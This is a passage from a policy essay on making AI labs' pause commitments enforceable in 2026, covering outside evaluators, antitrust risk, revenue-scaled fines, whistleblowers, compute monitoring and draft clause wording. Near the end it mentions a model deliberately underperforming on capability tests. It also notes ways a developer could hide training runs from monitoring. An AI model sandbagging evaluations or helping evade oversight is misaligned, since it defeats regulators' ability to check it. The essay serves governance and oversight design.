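Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 without a clear legal duty, which is good evidence against the claim that competition makes any voluntary halt impossible. Recruitment may be one reason they did so. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once candidates told them this. If so, reputation is worth more than it appears from sales or share prices, although Amodei has an obvious interest in this explanation and gives no figures.

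The pauses were short, however, and existing products stayed on sale. Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) in September that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing, so the companies may not have stopped for long enough. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. A six-week pause would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a one-year halt could use up all of it.

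Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead allows. His group wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei rejects a full pause but also favours coordination with China, and notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Agreement is difficult even among American companies. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had presented three proposals for pacing AI to staff, and predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every leading developer to agree.

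Foreign competition is little reason to doubt that a developer would stop for a few weeks, but it is a strong reason to doubt that one would stop for a year or more unless foreign rivals stopped too. In none of the eight cases did an operator give up its main source of growth for that long while a competitor beyond the regulator's reach took its customers.

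## What would make AI pause commitments enforceable

Most AI developers' pause commitments are too vague to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 developers' safety frameworks. None scored above 50 percent for having a clear policy to halt development, and eight scored 25 percent or less. Clearer wording would help, but an enforceable commitment also needs an outsider who can check compliance and a sanction that outweighs the gain from continuing development. Most proposals for providing these depend on a government.

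### How current commitments measure up

The assessment, by the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, the researchers published a score, the passages they based it on and their reasoning. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which means that much of the shortfall does not come from unsolved science. The gap was widest in governance, where a company combining the best practices would have scored 75 percent and the median score was 20 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, which banks and airlines have done for decades.

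Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rule.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which can differ a lot from what they do. Anthropic had the best score in December 2025 and withdrew its pledge to pause two months later.

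*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that 16 companies acted on the eight voluntary commitments they made to the Biden administration between July 2023 and July 2024, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for answers. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 percent and Apple at 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

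A company that scored zero may still have kept its word. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories hardly develop models at all, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The study is better evidence that outsiders had no established way to check the promises. None of the commitments required a company to stop anything, so they were much easier to keep than a promise to halt. Wang and colleagues recommend writing future commitments more precisely, fitting them to each company's business, and requiring companies to report what they did, for example after six months.

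Since then, laws in California and the EU have given some frameworks legal force, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let in outside evaluators. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Outsiders can now see more of what developers do, but the promises to halt are no firmer than before, and Anthropic's is weaker.

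### An outside evaluator

A developer that runs its own tests can decide that its model has not quite reached the trigger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whatever its rivals did.

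Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The Wells Fargo case supports this. The bank kept working on its repairs because the Federal Reserve could leave the growth cap in place. An AI evaluator who can only report findings leaves the company to decide whether to pause.

Amodei's evaluators would verify and report, but the September proposal does not let them declare that a trigger has been met. If they could, a developer would have to either halt or openly break its commitment. Evaluators would still have to make difficult judgements, as METR did when it studied whether Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress. Lifland thinks disputed calls are unavoidable with current methods of assessing risk, but would rather the government made them than the companies. That seems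 right, provided the developer does not choose or pay the evaluator, as Abbott did with its expert.

### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

An evaluator does nothing about the cost of stopping alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in its title: every developer might be better off if all of them slowed down, but each gains by carrying on while the others stop. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggested a way out in 2023:

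1. Developers or outsiders test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models.
3. The developer or an auditor notifies the other developers, who also stop work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

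Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. This would cost them much more than the voluntary pauses of 2026, which left existing products on sale. But it would reduce the gain from continuing (G in the simple test of when stopping is worthwhile), because a developer that paused would no longer lose customers to rivals that had not.

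Alaga and Schuett's scheme does not specify which models count as similar to one that failed, so a company whose own model passed would have an incentive to argue that the two were different.

The legal problem may be harder. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they ordinarily condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause could look like such a deal, and that the risk depends on how developers arrange it:

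| Version | How a pause begins | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Formal agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses | Lower than for a formal agreement, but still substantial |
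| Legal duty | A statute requires developers to pause | Largely disappears |

Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. An engineers' association once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

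Federal agencies could reduce the antitrust risk by explaining when they would weigh the benefits of a pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes Anthropic asking for such guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC have since opened an inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors. But guidance would not bind the states, so a statute would be safer. Felstead opposes a general exemption for AI companies, which could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

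### Penalties that grow with revenue

A fixed fine becomes less of a deterrent as a company grows. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or deter the release of dangerous models. Civil penalties would be tied to a developer's global annual revenue and would increase for repeated violations.

Whether a fine deters a developer depends heavily on the percentage of revenue it takes. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $14 billion expects to gain $1.4 billion by training through a 30-day halt, and sees a 50 percent chance of being fined. Leaving reputation aside, the fine would have to exceed $2.8 billion, or 20 percent of annual revenue, to make stopping worthwhile. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be $420 million, which would be too little even if the developer were certain to be fined.

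Revenue is also a poor measure of what some developers stand to gain. A young company with few customers could owe almost nothing while its investors expected the next model to be worth billions, so the law would need a high minimum fine as well. Automatic daily penalties for a breach would also leave a regulator less room to settle for a fraction of the maximum.

Lawsuits by people harmed by AI are another possible sanction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that new safety laws should not shield developers from such lawsuits, and that liability alone is not enough. Victims can usually sue only after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns.

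### Limits on late amendments

Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment. But a log does not prevent developers from weakening their commitments. Anthropic keeps one, and it explained at length why it was withdrawing its pledge.

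A stronger rule would let a developer tighten its framework at any time, but a looser version would apply only to models whose training began at least 90 days after that version was published. A company whose model was weeks from a threshold could still delete its promise to halt, but the promise would continue to cover that model.

Some late changes are justified, because a test can turn out to measure the wrong thing. The evaluator or a regulator could approve urgent corrections, much as a court can modify a consent decree. A bigger drawback of limiting amendments is that a company has good reason to make a weaker promise if it cannot easily loosen it later. The limits would therefore work best if the law also set minimum requirements for every framework.

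### Protection for staff who report breaches

Alaga and Schuett suggest a whistleblower programme for employees who learn that their company has decided not to test a model. Employees could report to the company's ethics board, its internal auditors, or a regulator. They could also use the programme to report that a halted run has restarted.

Of these, only the regulator is outside the company's control. California's whistleblower protection does not clearly cover reports to evaluators such as METR, which may understand such reports better than a regulator would. A law could name approved evaluators as protected recipients and give whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as whistleblowers received in the Abbott settlement. The reward would matter because employees who own company stock could lose money by reporting a breach.

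Employees can make such reports to embedded evaluators with little added risk, because the evaluators already have access to sensitive material. Companies can reasonably object to letting employees speak freely to anyone, which would be reckless because the reports may reveal dangerous information, such as details of a software flaw that a model has discovered.

### Checking what the computers are doing

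An evaluator must also be able to confirm that training has stopped. Large runs are hard to hide from someone with access to the computing records. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations takes 50,000 chips about 46 days. A developer could register its planned runs in advance, and the evaluator could compare them with logs of which chips worked on which job.

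The evaluator would have to establish what a data centre's computers were running during a pause, because measuring electricity use would not be enough. Alaga and Schuett cite advice that developers should plan to fill idle computers with other projects during a pause, so a site could use as much power as before. Rojas notes that smaller research projects are continuing during Anthropic's current delay and will let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. A developer that wanted to cheat could also split a forbidden run among several sites or label it as routine work.

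Lifland's group thinks capping the computing power developers may use for AI research is simpler and more promising than blocking models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. With a cap, nobody has to decide how dangerous a model is, just as the Fed did not have to judge Wells Fargo's loans to see whether the bank had grown. But better methods can produce a more capable model from the same computing power, so a cap would have to tighten over time to have the same effect. Such methods have driven much of AI's recent progress, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan.

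### Amodei's proposals for Congress

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay accompanying Anthropic's proposal, compared advanced AI models to aircraft, which cannot carry passengers until they pass safety tests. Government or licensed private testers would examine every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, with safeguards against political favouritism. Days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's newest models offline without any such safeguards.

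Amodei went further in November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists the elements of the law he wants:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would complete one whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Mandatory testing.** The government could block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined administrative process.
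- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A waiting period.** For a time, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- **A limit on pace.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training comes closest to an enforceable halt. But its trigger is an "unacceptable risk to the public", a phrase as vague as the wording in many company frameworks. Unless the law or the agency defined that phrase in advance, developers again could not prepare for an order or know what would end it.

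The waiting period is easier to enforce because it starts and ends on known dates. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The group generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In practice, developers would probably dispute which models were "significantly" more capable.

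The rule would restrict something developers already find valuable. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a day before the essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants Congress to require. That gap is understandable for a company acting alone, and it illustrates why Amodei wants a law that binds everyone.

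*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted in June that critics would accuse the company of seeking rules that lock in its dominance. The accusation has some merit, because a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. However, a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small developers, and the power to block training would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals.

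Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and that too few Republicans were likely to vote to override a veto. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans might be willing to cooperate. Even if they are, a federal duty to halt is probably some way off.

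### Rewriting a vague clause

Suppose a developer's framework contains this sentence: "If a model shows dangerous cyber capabilities, we may pause its development as appropriate until we are confident in our safeguards." The developer could carry on indefinitely without breaking it. An enforceable version would need wording like this:

| Part | New wording | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model breaks into at least 3 of 10 well-protected test networks without human help, or the tests are still unfinished 14 days after their due date | Deciding that an ability is not quite "dangerous", or stalling the tests |
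| Measurer | An evaluator whom the regulator appoints runs the tests every 30 days during training | Grading one's own model, or choosing when to announce the result |
| Scope | The developer stops all training and use of the model, and of any model built from it or trained with as much computing power, except for safety work the evaluator approves | Pausing only part of the work, or continuing it under another name |
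| Deadline | Work stops within 24 hours of the evaluator's written notice, and any appeal comes afterwards | Finishing the run while lawyers argue |
| Exit condition | The evaluator certifies that the safeguards blocked at least 99 percent of 1,000 new attempts at misuse, and that an outside team failed to steal the weights | Restarting as soon as the company feels "confident" |
| Sanction | The developer owes three days' average revenue for each day of forbidden work | Treating the fine as a business expense |
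| Amendment | A looser version applies only to models whose training starts at least 90 days after its publication | Deleting the promise when the trigger is near |

The developer with revenue of $14 billion would face a penalty of about $115 million a day, or $3.45 billion for training through a 30-day halt, if the regulator acted. With a 50% chance of enforcement, the expected penalty is about $1.7 billion. That is more than the $1.4 billion the developer hoped to gain, so it would do better to stop.

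The thresholds are only illustrations, and experts would have to set the real ones. A trigger set too low would cause needless halts, and one set too high would cause a halt too late. The clause also can't catch a model that deliberately does badly on the tests.

A developer could adopt most of this without waiting for Congress by signing a contract with an evaluator. Alaga and Schuett note that a developer could be liable under contract law for breaking a legally binding commitment. The antitrust risk would be low if the contract did not depend on what competitors did. But the developer would then bear the losses from a halt alone while its rivals carried on, which is the situation that led Anthropic to withdraw its pledge. A statute with the same terms would remove that disadvantage against American rivals but not foreign ones.
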